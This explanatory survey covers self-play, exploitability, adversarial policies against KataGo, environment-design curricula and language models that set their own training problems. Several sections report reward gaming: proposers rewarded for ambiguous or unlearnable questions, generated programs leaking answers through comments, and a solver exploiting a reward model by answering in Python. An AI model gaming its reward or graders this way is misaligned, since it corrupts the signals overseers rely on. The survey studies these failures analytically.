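Plain self-play reached almost the highest rating, but it left the agent losing to some of its own earlier versions. Adding past opponents largely fixed this without weakening the agent. Adding main exploiters then raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same two additions raised a measure of how well the whole league withstands exploitation from 6 to 35 and then 62 per cent. An agent trained without human games reached a rating of only 149, so those games mattered even more than the league.

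### Detecting a cycle

An agent's win rate against its latest copy stays near one half whether it is improving or cycling through the same strategies. A payoff table, which records how each saved version does against every other, can distinguish the two. If the agent is improving and the game is transitive, each version beats all earlier ones, whereas in a cycle some older version beats a newer one.

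Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving an exploiter in the payoff table for the whole AlphaStar league, but only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each agent won at least 70 per cent of its games against the next. The equilibrium of the table gave little weight to old players, another sign that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies.

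But a payoff table covers only the agents in it, so one that contains rock and paper but not scissors looks transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

Exploitability is a stricter test. It measures how much the best possible opponent b gains against agent π, beyond the value v that each game has when both sides play perfectly:

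exploitability(π) = max over b of u(b, π) − v

Here u is the average result for b, and v is zero in a symmetric game. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper always beats it. If it plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, its exploitability is 0.25, and if it plays each move a third of the time, its exploitability is 0.

The calculation is possible for small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions. Researchers instead train an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent, and the opponent's winnings give a lower bound on how much the best possible opponent could win. If the trained opponent fails to win, the agent may still have a weakness that the opponent did not find. Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less because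 it searches directly for situations where an agent blunders.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

AlphaZero had no league and still became superhuman. Chess and Go suit plain self-play because ratings predict their results well. Under the Elo model, the probability that v beats w is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant. A much weaker opponent teaches an agent almost nothing, because P is already close to 1 and hardly changes as the agent improves. An opponent of equal strength avoids this problem, and self-play always supplies one. Cycles are also more common in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, and chess and Go have neither. AlphaZero's search helps as well, because the network learns to imitate moves chosen after looking ahead and does not depend only on who won.

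A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still be easy to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which trains much like AlphaZero. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

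The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the protected program.

This adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until just before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Even with 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

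The same adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. The three form a cycle even though KataGo is far above human level, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that play becomes more transitive as skill increases. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

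KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a retrained network. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

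| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (network of December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more attack positions (network of May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
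| Same network | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone attack was new, and gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. Most of the other attacks used rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. These differences are slight to a human player, but KataGo did not generalize from one kind of ring to the next.

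The defences did make the attacks require more computation, and each worked well against attacks it had already faced. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An agent that always plays an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to discover them. Leagues and PSRO might help, but neither team tested them on Go. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so it is unknown whether the latest version of KataGo has the same weakness.

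### Language models that play games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training included no problems from those subjects.

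The first version of the training method failed partway through a 400-step run. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until the model gave only a move such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse and attribute it to noisy updates caused by one model learning from two sides with opposite rewards.

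Their remedy is to keep a separate running average b of the reward for each role in each game:

advantage = reward − b

Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games, and a win earns +1 and a loss −1. The average reward is then +0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second. With one average for both roles, every win has an advantage of 1. With separate averages, a win has an advantage of 0.4 for the first player and 1.6 for the second, so the model gets less credit for moving first. When separate averages were used, the model's reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

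Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Against one fixed language model, the win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but the gains in reasoning levelled off once the learner had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a steady challenge, but an agent cycling through the same strategies could produce the same figures, so the outside tests are better evidence of progress.

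Language models can also write the players as computer programs. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) did this for a chase between two vehicles. They were mainly concerned that self-play gets stuck on one kind of strategy, since small changes to it only make it worse. A language model can rewrite the whole program and switch to a different approach. One of their methods keeps an archive of programs, and the model compares each new program with similar ones there. A program with a new strategy joins the archive, and any other has to beat the most similar one to replace it. The best programs from this method did better than strong human-designed ones. So did those from a simpler method that kept only one program per side, although the archive gave the best results overall.

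*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea for a wide range of games. The opponent changes when the new programs have almost nothing left to gain against it, or when they stop improving. In games with more than two players, past opponents fill the other seats to guard against cycles.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured cycles among programs that a language model wrote for *Core War*, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round produced a program that had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. The number of three-way cycles fell by 77 per cent when each new program faced up to ten previous winners instead of one.

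Within each round, the method kept the best program for each combination of memory used and number of processes started. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best program overall, the search got worse, especially in later rounds. Even with past opponents, the winning programs from 96 separate runs became slightly more alike in how they performed against human-written opponents, though their code remained as varied as before.

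The programs also learned to beat or draw with a growing share of the human-written programs, which they had not trained against. This happened even when each new program faced only the previous winner and cycles were common. An agent can therefore cycle against its past versions and still get stronger against other opponents.

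## Why do systems that generate training environments drift to impossible or stale ones?

In self-play, the opponent supplies the challenge and the rules stay the same. Other systems vary the environment. A proposer creates mazes, obstacle courses or household chores, and a solver practises on them. If the proposer is rewarded when the solver fails, it tends to create environments that are impossible to solve. With a milder reward, it can keep producing environments that the solver can no longer learn from.

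### Failures in coevolution

Researchers who evolved populations of programs knew about both failures by the 1990s. In coevolution, two populations, such as problems and solvers, evolve together, and each individual's chance of reproducing depends on its results against the other population. Jason Noble's lecture slides on how coevolution can go wrong start with disengagement, which happens when one side becomes so strong that the contests no longer separate good individuals from bad ones.

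Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied this in 2001 with a game in which each player is a number and the higher number wins. Suppose the problems are 40, 45 and 50, and the solvers are 10, 20 and 30. Every solver loses every contest, so 30 scores no better than 10 and is no more likely to reproduce. The problems all have the same perfect score, so they stop improving too. If the solvers were 35, 43 and 48, they would win zero, one and two contests, and selection could favour the best. For the same reason, a language model gets no update from a group of answers that are all wrong.

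In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Pollack described a less obvious failure, the mediocre stable state, in which both sides settle into a routine and neither gains by changing it, even though much better play is possible. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still presents the central difficulty as avoiding both this state and the collapse of one side.

As in self-play, the scores alone don't show whether the two populations are improving, because they stay level whether both improve or neither does. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller got around this by testing each generation against opponents from every other generation, which produces a table much like the payoff tables for self-play.

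In 1997, Christopher Rosin suggested countering disengagement by rewarding problems that at least one solver can solve. This stops impossible problems from taking over, although easy ones can still survive. Other researchers reduced what they called virulence by giving the highest score to problems that most, but not all, solvers fail to solve.

### Three rewards for a proposer

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the modern version of the problem its name. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the system chooses those settings during training. The simplest method is to choose them at random, but randomly placed blocks hardly ever form a real maze.

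The table compares three rewards for a proposer. The solver scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, p is its pass rate, and regret is the best achievable score minus the solver's average score.

| Maze | p | Best achievable score | Reward for a low score (−p) | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

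A proposer that minimizes the solver's score chooses the impossible maze, which teaches nothing. Regret and p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, both favour the solvable maze. These two rewards differ when a maze is possible but the solver never gets through it. Regret is 1, the highest value in this example, but p(1 − p) is zero. Regret therefore favours mazes that may be far too hard for the solver, while p(1 − p) favours those it already solves about half the time.

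*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains p(1 − p) as expected improvement, where p is the probability that the solver gets a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much its pass rate can still rise. The score comes from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and others, who showed that in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest score gives the greatest expected gain at each step.

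### Using a second learner to estimate regret

The difficulty with regret is that the system rarely knows the best achievable score. A second learner can at least show that a task is possible. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar and colleagues used two copies of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice moves around the environment for a while, and Bob then has to either repeat what Alice did or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Alice's reward is proportional to

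max(0, t_B − t_A)

and Bob's reward falls as t_B rises. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, Alice earns 15 units, and if Bob is just as quick, Alice earns nothing. The best tasks for Alice are therefore quick for Alice and slow for Bob. All of this reward is internal, so the two agents can practise without any outside task. But Alice works inside an existing environment and can only set tasks that Alice can already do.

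Dennis and colleagues let the proposer build the environment as well. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains the solver, which they call the protagonist, alongside a second agent called the antagonist. One round works as follows:

1. The proposer places the starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
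3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average score.
4. The proposer and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the solver receives its negative.

Suppose the antagonist scores 0, 0.9, 0 and 0.8 in four attempts and the solver scores 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average, or 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the proposer gets no reward for building it.

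The reward is also higher for easier mazes among those the solver fails. An agent scores more for reaching the goal quickly, so the antagonist might score 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the solver fails both, the proposer gets a higher reward for the short one. Once the solver has learned that maze, the proposer has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the solver in human-designed mazes it had never seen. In one called Labyrinth, it reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for a solver trained with a score-minimizing proposer and none for one trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, it succeeded in 18 per cent of trials, and the other two solvers never succeeded.

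In another experiment, a score-minimizing proposer pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers raised the proposer's strength gradually over 300 rounds. After that, it disengaged: it was strong enough to make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's proposer had the same strength but kept the task possible.

However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. When the two agents have similar weaknesses, the proposer is not rewarded for building mazes that would expose those weaknesses, and training can settle into a mediocre stable state.

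### When regret cannot fall

Dennis and colleagues prove that if their three agents reach a suitable equilibrium, no policy has lower worst-case regret than the solver's. They also prove that minimizing worst-case regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and success and failure are clearly distinct. But training may not reach the equilibrium, and some sets of environments have no such policy.

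*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot see which one. The correct arm earns +1 and the wrong one −1, so an agent that guesses earns 0 on average. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1, and training cannot reduce it. The proposer can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so the regret is at most 0.9. A proposer that maximizes regret therefore keeps building T-mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises in a maze it could learn to solve.

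An earlier theoretical counterexample in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) has the same pattern. It has two levels, and every policy loses an amount B on one or the other at least half the time. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least B/2, and levels with less regret than that don't affect the worst case.

An environment designer faces the noisy-television problem when the solver's score depends on something the solver cannot predict. Scoring environments by p(1 − p), where p is the solver's pass rate, does not avoid this problem, because a solver that guesses in a T-maze passes half the time, which gives the environment the maximum score.

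Beukman and colleagues' remedy, called ReMiDi, trains in stages:

1. Train against a regret-maximizing proposer until neither side is changing much.
2. Fix the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels this proposer chose.
3. Remove those levels, along with any that look identical to them, and train a new proposer and solver on the rest.
4. Repeat with the levels that remain.

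One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The proposer could show the solver the answer or hide it, and hidden answers carried ten times the reward and penalty. Ordinary regret-based training used hidden answers almost exclusively. When the answer was hidden, solvers trained with either method found the correct lever about one time in 64, the best that guessing allows. When it was visible, the solver trained with ReMiDi was always right, while the other still behaved almost randomly. Both solvers had reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, so the guarantee held equally for each despite this difference in what they had learned.

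Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that cannot fall, and they acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level, and another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to pick out the worst levels consistently. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, and this is often impractical to work out.

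### When the estimate follows success

Many later systems don't train an antagonist. They generate random levels, give each one a score meant to approximate regret, and replay those with the highest scores. One common score averages the following quantity over the steps of an attempt:

best score so far on this level − the solver's own prediction of its score

Suppose the solver always earns 0.9 in a certain maze but predicts only 0.6, because it sees little of the maze at a time. The estimated regret is 0.9 minus 0.6, or 0.3, though the solver has nothing left to learn there. In a solvable maze that it has never solved, the true regret is large, but its best score so far is 0, so the estimate cannot be positive unless the prediction is negative. The estimate therefore ranks the mastered maze above the unsolved one.

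Rutherford and colleagues found a similar bias in practice. They collected 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that navigates to a goal with a laser rangefinder. The levels were spread evenly from never solved to always solved. The estimate above had no correlation with p(1 − p) and a slight positive correlation with the pass rate. Another common estimate, which averages the amounts by which results exceed the solver's predictions, correlated weakly with p(1 − p) but was so noisy that it also selected levels the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is that the robot's limited view makes its predictions poor.

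An alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures the pass rate, p, directly. By default, it tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of each training batch comes from these 1,000 levels and half from new random ones, and the system reselects the 1,000 after every 50 updates.

To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and compared results on the levels where each trained agent did worst. Their method had the best worst-case results in the robot task and in two families of grid worlds. But the methods performed about the same when averaged over all levels of the robot task, so the gain was in robustness to hard levels. In one of the grid worlds, most methods also did equally well on hand-designed mazes.

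Rutherford and colleagues also tested a proposer that scored levels by 1 − p and could choose only solvable ones, which makes the score close to true regret. It did as well as a proposer that used p(1 − p), but it did badly when it could also choose impossible levels. These results support regret as a goal when the system can measure it. Beukman and colleagues show that training can stall even when regret is measured exactly. The two findings are compatible because the T-mazes and hidden levers were designed to hide information the agent needs.

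Sampling for Learnability applies only to tasks with a pass-or-fail result and no randomness in the environment. It also needs many extra attempts to measure pass rates, which is practical in a fast simulator but may not be elsewhere. If the space of possible environments is very large, random generation may rarely produce a valid one.

### POET and the minimal criterion

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe a system that builds a growing collection of environments, each with its own agent, without estimating regret. The environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

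POET starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

- **New environments.** A course can have offspring once its agent scores at least 200 on it. POET makes random changes to the course and tries an existing agent on each new version. It discards versions on which the agent scores below 50 or above 300, since they are too hard or too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like the courses already in its archive. When the active collection is full, the oldest course makes way for a new one.
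- **Training.** Each agent continues to practise on its own course.
- **Transfer tests.** POET regularly tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if a current solver could get through it. This rules out any maze just beyond the solvers' present ability, so difficulty rises only by chance. POET's lower limit of 50 points is well below the score for solving a course, so POET can keep a course that an agent seems likely to master with practice. But people chose the limits for this walker, and a different task would need different ones.

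When Wang and colleagues turned off transfers between courses, POET never solved any course in their hardest category. In one run with transfers on, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this agent transferred back to the flat course, where further practice brought its score to 349. Without the transfer, the crouching agent reached only 309 after the same amount of training. Across three runs, about half of all transfer tests replaced the agent already on the course.

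Training a new agent directly on POET's courses did not work. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles rather than risk a fall. Wang and colleagues then tried a conventional curriculum that gradually made a flat course more like the target, using as much computation as POET had used to solve the target. This often worked for the easiest of three categories of course, but not for the two harder ones.

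POET can still go stale. Its gaps and stumps have a maximum size, so the system may eventually run out of harder terrain to generate. The walker's body is also fixed, which limits how far it can jump. Wang and colleagues suggest describing terrain in richer ways and letting the body evolve too.

### Novelty and dull variations

POET's preference for unfamiliar courses comes from novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed. Novelty search ignores the goal and selects individuals only for how much their behaviour differs from an archive of earlier behaviours. This can help when the obvious measure of progress is misleading. In a maze where the direct route to the goal ends in a wall, agents selected for closeness to the goal get stuck at the wall. Under novelty search, stopping there soon ceases to be new, so selection favours agents that go elsewhere, and one of them may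 find the way round.

The weakness is in how the system measures difference. It can count thousands of behaviours as new when they differ only trivially, and a large enough environment always allows more such behaviours.

Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness, because dull tasks can be learnable too. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that keeps rearranging the cutlery in slightly new ways. Each arrangement takes some learning, so the robot can make progress forever without trying anything else.

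The OMNI paper compared three curricula in *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The tasks included 15 interesting ones, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, 90 repetitive versions of these, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The first curriculum chose tasks at random, and the second favoured those whose pass rates had recently changed. The third, OMNI, built on the second by asking the language model GPT-3 which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and making the boring ones a thousand times less likely to be chosen. A task counted as learned if the agent's pass rate was at least 20 per cent.

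| Curriculum | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Interesting and repetitive tasks learned, out of 105 | Average pass rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

Choosing tasks by learning progress avoided the impossible ones but spent much of the training on repetitive ones. With the language model's help, the agent learned more tasks, even counting the repetitive ones, probably because new skills made those easier. The language model did almost as well as a judge that was given the researchers' own choice of interesting tasks. It also identified boring tasks that combined other tasks or reworded them.

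These judgements were fairly easy because the researchers had made the boring tasks by rewording, repeating or combining the interesting ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks with OMNI, compared with 2 under learning progress alone and none under random choice. But the other two curricula drew on randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard, so much of OMNI's advantage may have come from suitable difficulty rather than from choosing interesting tasks.

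Zhang and colleagues expect the language model's judgement of what is interesting to become less reliable if a proposer is trained to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proposer might learn which descriptions the model rates as interesting and attach them to trivial tasks. OMNI largely avoided this in the experiments because nothing was trained to satisfy the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest continually correcting the model with human feedback.

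### Should the judge change too?

Recent papers differ on how far the standard of success should change as the learner improves. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many of coevolution's failures, including cycles and disengagement, to the lack of a reference that is stable but still improves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues against the fixed tests usually used for self-improving agents. It lets the evaluators evolve with the agents, under controls on how the standard changes, so that agents can keep improving after they outgrow a benchmark.

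A changing evaluator brings back the problem that Cliff and Miller studied. If an agent's score rises from 70 to 80 while the evaluator changes, the agent may have improved or the evaluation may have become easier. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, a page on coevolution research, describes Pareto-coevolution, which treats coevolution as a multi-objective problem. If each opponent counts as a separate objective, a new player cannot make up for losing to an old opponent by beating a new one. The same test would work for evolving evaluators if the system kept the old ones and scored each new agent with them too.

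## What do language models propose when they are rewarded for difficulty?

Most systems in which language models set their own problems reward the proposer according to how much trouble the solver has. Proposers learn to write harder problems this way, but they can also earn the reward with ambiguous, convoluted or nearly impossible ones. Unlike a maze generator, which can only place walls, a language model can write any question, including one with no answer or with two.

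### The Absolute Zero loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write and solve short Python exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write a program that fits several examples. One round works as follows:

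1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. If the solver's task is to write the program, the proposer instead takes an existing program and adds new inputs and a hint.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks the answers.
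4. The proposer receives a reward based on the pass rate p.
5. A single update trains the model in both roles.

The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

Suppose the solver attempts each exercise eight times. The proposer earns 0.125 if the solver succeeds seven times, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, 0.875 if it succeeds once, and nothing if it never succeeds. The highest reward therefore goes to exercises that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as favouring moderate difficulty.

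With few attempts, a very hard exercise will often have no successes. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is

E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

For eight attempts, this peaks at about 0.65, when p is about one quarter.

The researchers started the loop with one program, which returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, which had trained on human-made problems, scored 48.6.

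### The R-Zero loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used mathematics questions in ordinary language, which Python cannot check. They trained two separate copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, and used the solver's majority answer in place of a verified one:

1. The proposer writes questions. Its instructions ask for competition problems that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve.
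2. The solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p̂ is the share of answers that match it.
3. The proposer trains for five steps on a reward based on p̂, less a penalty for repetition.
4. The proposer writes 8,000 more questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A gate keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the pseudo-label.
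5. The solver trains for 15 steps on those questions, earning a reward when it matches the pseudo-label.

The proposer's reward, before the penalty, is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. It is 0.6 when the share that agrees is either 0.3 or 0.7.

Huang and colleagues justify the formula with a bound from earlier work. The KL divergence of the solver's policy from the best possible policy is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β is a constant that controls how varied the answers stay. The bound is highest when p̂ is one half, so those questions should leave the solver the most to learn. But in R-Zero, the best possible policy always matches the pseudo-label, so the bound shows how far training could move the solver, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

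Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9. To check whether the questions were getting harder, the researchers took 200 from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the first round got 59 per cent of the first set right, 53 per cent of the second and 47 per cent of the third.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the proposer was raising the difficulty. The trend was less steady for the untrained model, which scored 48, 52.5 and 44 per cent. Ambiguous questions could also have lowered the scores, because GPT-4o and the solver may have interpreted the same question differently.

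### Why an ambiguous question earns the same reward

Suppose the proposer generates the question "How many days are there from 3 March to 10 March?" The answer is 7 if the first day does not count and 8 if it does. Suppose the solver gives each answer half the time. Suppose it also solves an algebra problem half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The table shows possible results from ten attempts at each question.

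| Split of the ten answers | Probability | Proposer's reward | Does the gate keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 0.4 | No |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | No |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 0 | No |

Both questions have an expected reward of about 0.75 and pass the gate 89 per cent of the time. A question with three equally likely answers has an expected reward of 0.87 and passes 99 per cent of the time.

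If the majority answer to the algebra problem is right, training on it may teach the solver a method that works elsewhere. But the majority answer to the date question depends on chance, so training may reward counting the first day on one such question and leaving it out on the next. The solver then has no consistent rule to learn and may stay undecided about questions of this kind. If it does, the model proposing them keeps earning reward for them after the solver has mastered the algebra, much as a curious agent keeps earning reward for watching static.

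Huang and colleagues present the gate as partial protection, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. When they removed it, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and a general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. The gate helps, but it removes ambiguous questions only if the answers scatter widely. If the answers split evenly between two or three readings, the question appears to be ideally difficult.

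*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends R-Zero to questions about images, similarly objects that the reward measures how confused the solver is, and a confusing question need not improve the solver's use of tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers. Whether this would exclude the date question depends on how disagreement is measured. If every solver is split evenly between 7 and 8, their answer distributions are identical, so comparing distributions would show no disagreement. Comparing each solver's most common answer would still show two solvers disagreeing about half the time.

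### A definite answer that is not worth learning

Absolute Zero avoids the date question because a program run on a given input has one output. But an exercise can have a definite answer and still teach nothing. For example, a program could square its input, add 7 and take the remainder after division by a large prime, repeat these steps a thousand times, then return the remainder after dividing the result by 4.

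The program contains no randomness, so it gives the same output on every run and passes the determinism check. The solver cannot work through a thousand long multiplications in one answer, so it has to guess among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, this gives the proposer an expected reward of 0.65, about the highest the formula allows. The update makes the reasoning before the lucky guesses more likely, although that reasoning had nothing to do with the result and won't help with the next input.

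The determinism check also lets through some truly random programs. For example, a program that departs from its usual output one time in ten will give the same output twice in a row 82 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues used two runs to save computing time. More runs would catch more of these programs but would never catch the scrambling program.

### Shortcuts in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues report simpler degenerate programs. In one experiment, they tried to make the exercises harder by building new programs out of old ones. About half the time, they told the proposer to write a program f that used between one and three earlier programs. The model often wrote an f that returned the earlier program's result, g(x), unchanged, which added a layer without making the exercise harder. The researchers suggested penalizing such programs but dropped the idea because composing programs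 had brought no clear benefit.

Other programs contained comments that explained what the code did, or global variables that gave away the answer. Performance fell when the researchers removed the comments, and it also fell when they removed the variables. They suggest that comments act as hints that make some otherwise impossible exercises solvable, and that the solver may still learn from working through an exercise whose answer is visible.

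### Language Self-Play and its quality score

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a more extreme reward for difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote general instructions and then responded to them. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict the responses people prefer, scored each response. The proposer's reward was minus the solver's average score:

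r = −V

The proposer's reward in Kuba and colleagues' work does not fall to zero when a task is impossible, unlike the rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The proposer has the same incentive as a maze builder that minimizes the solver's score. Kuba and colleagues relied on a KL penalty to keep the proposer from writing meaningless text.

Their sample instructions moved toward tasks that might be impossible. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses to the last two included a warning that the task might be impossible, followed by an attempt. The submarine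 design gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit one of the reward models by answering most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. A proposer rewarded for the solver's low scores has an incentive to look for tasks where this trick fails, whether or not people would find them useful.

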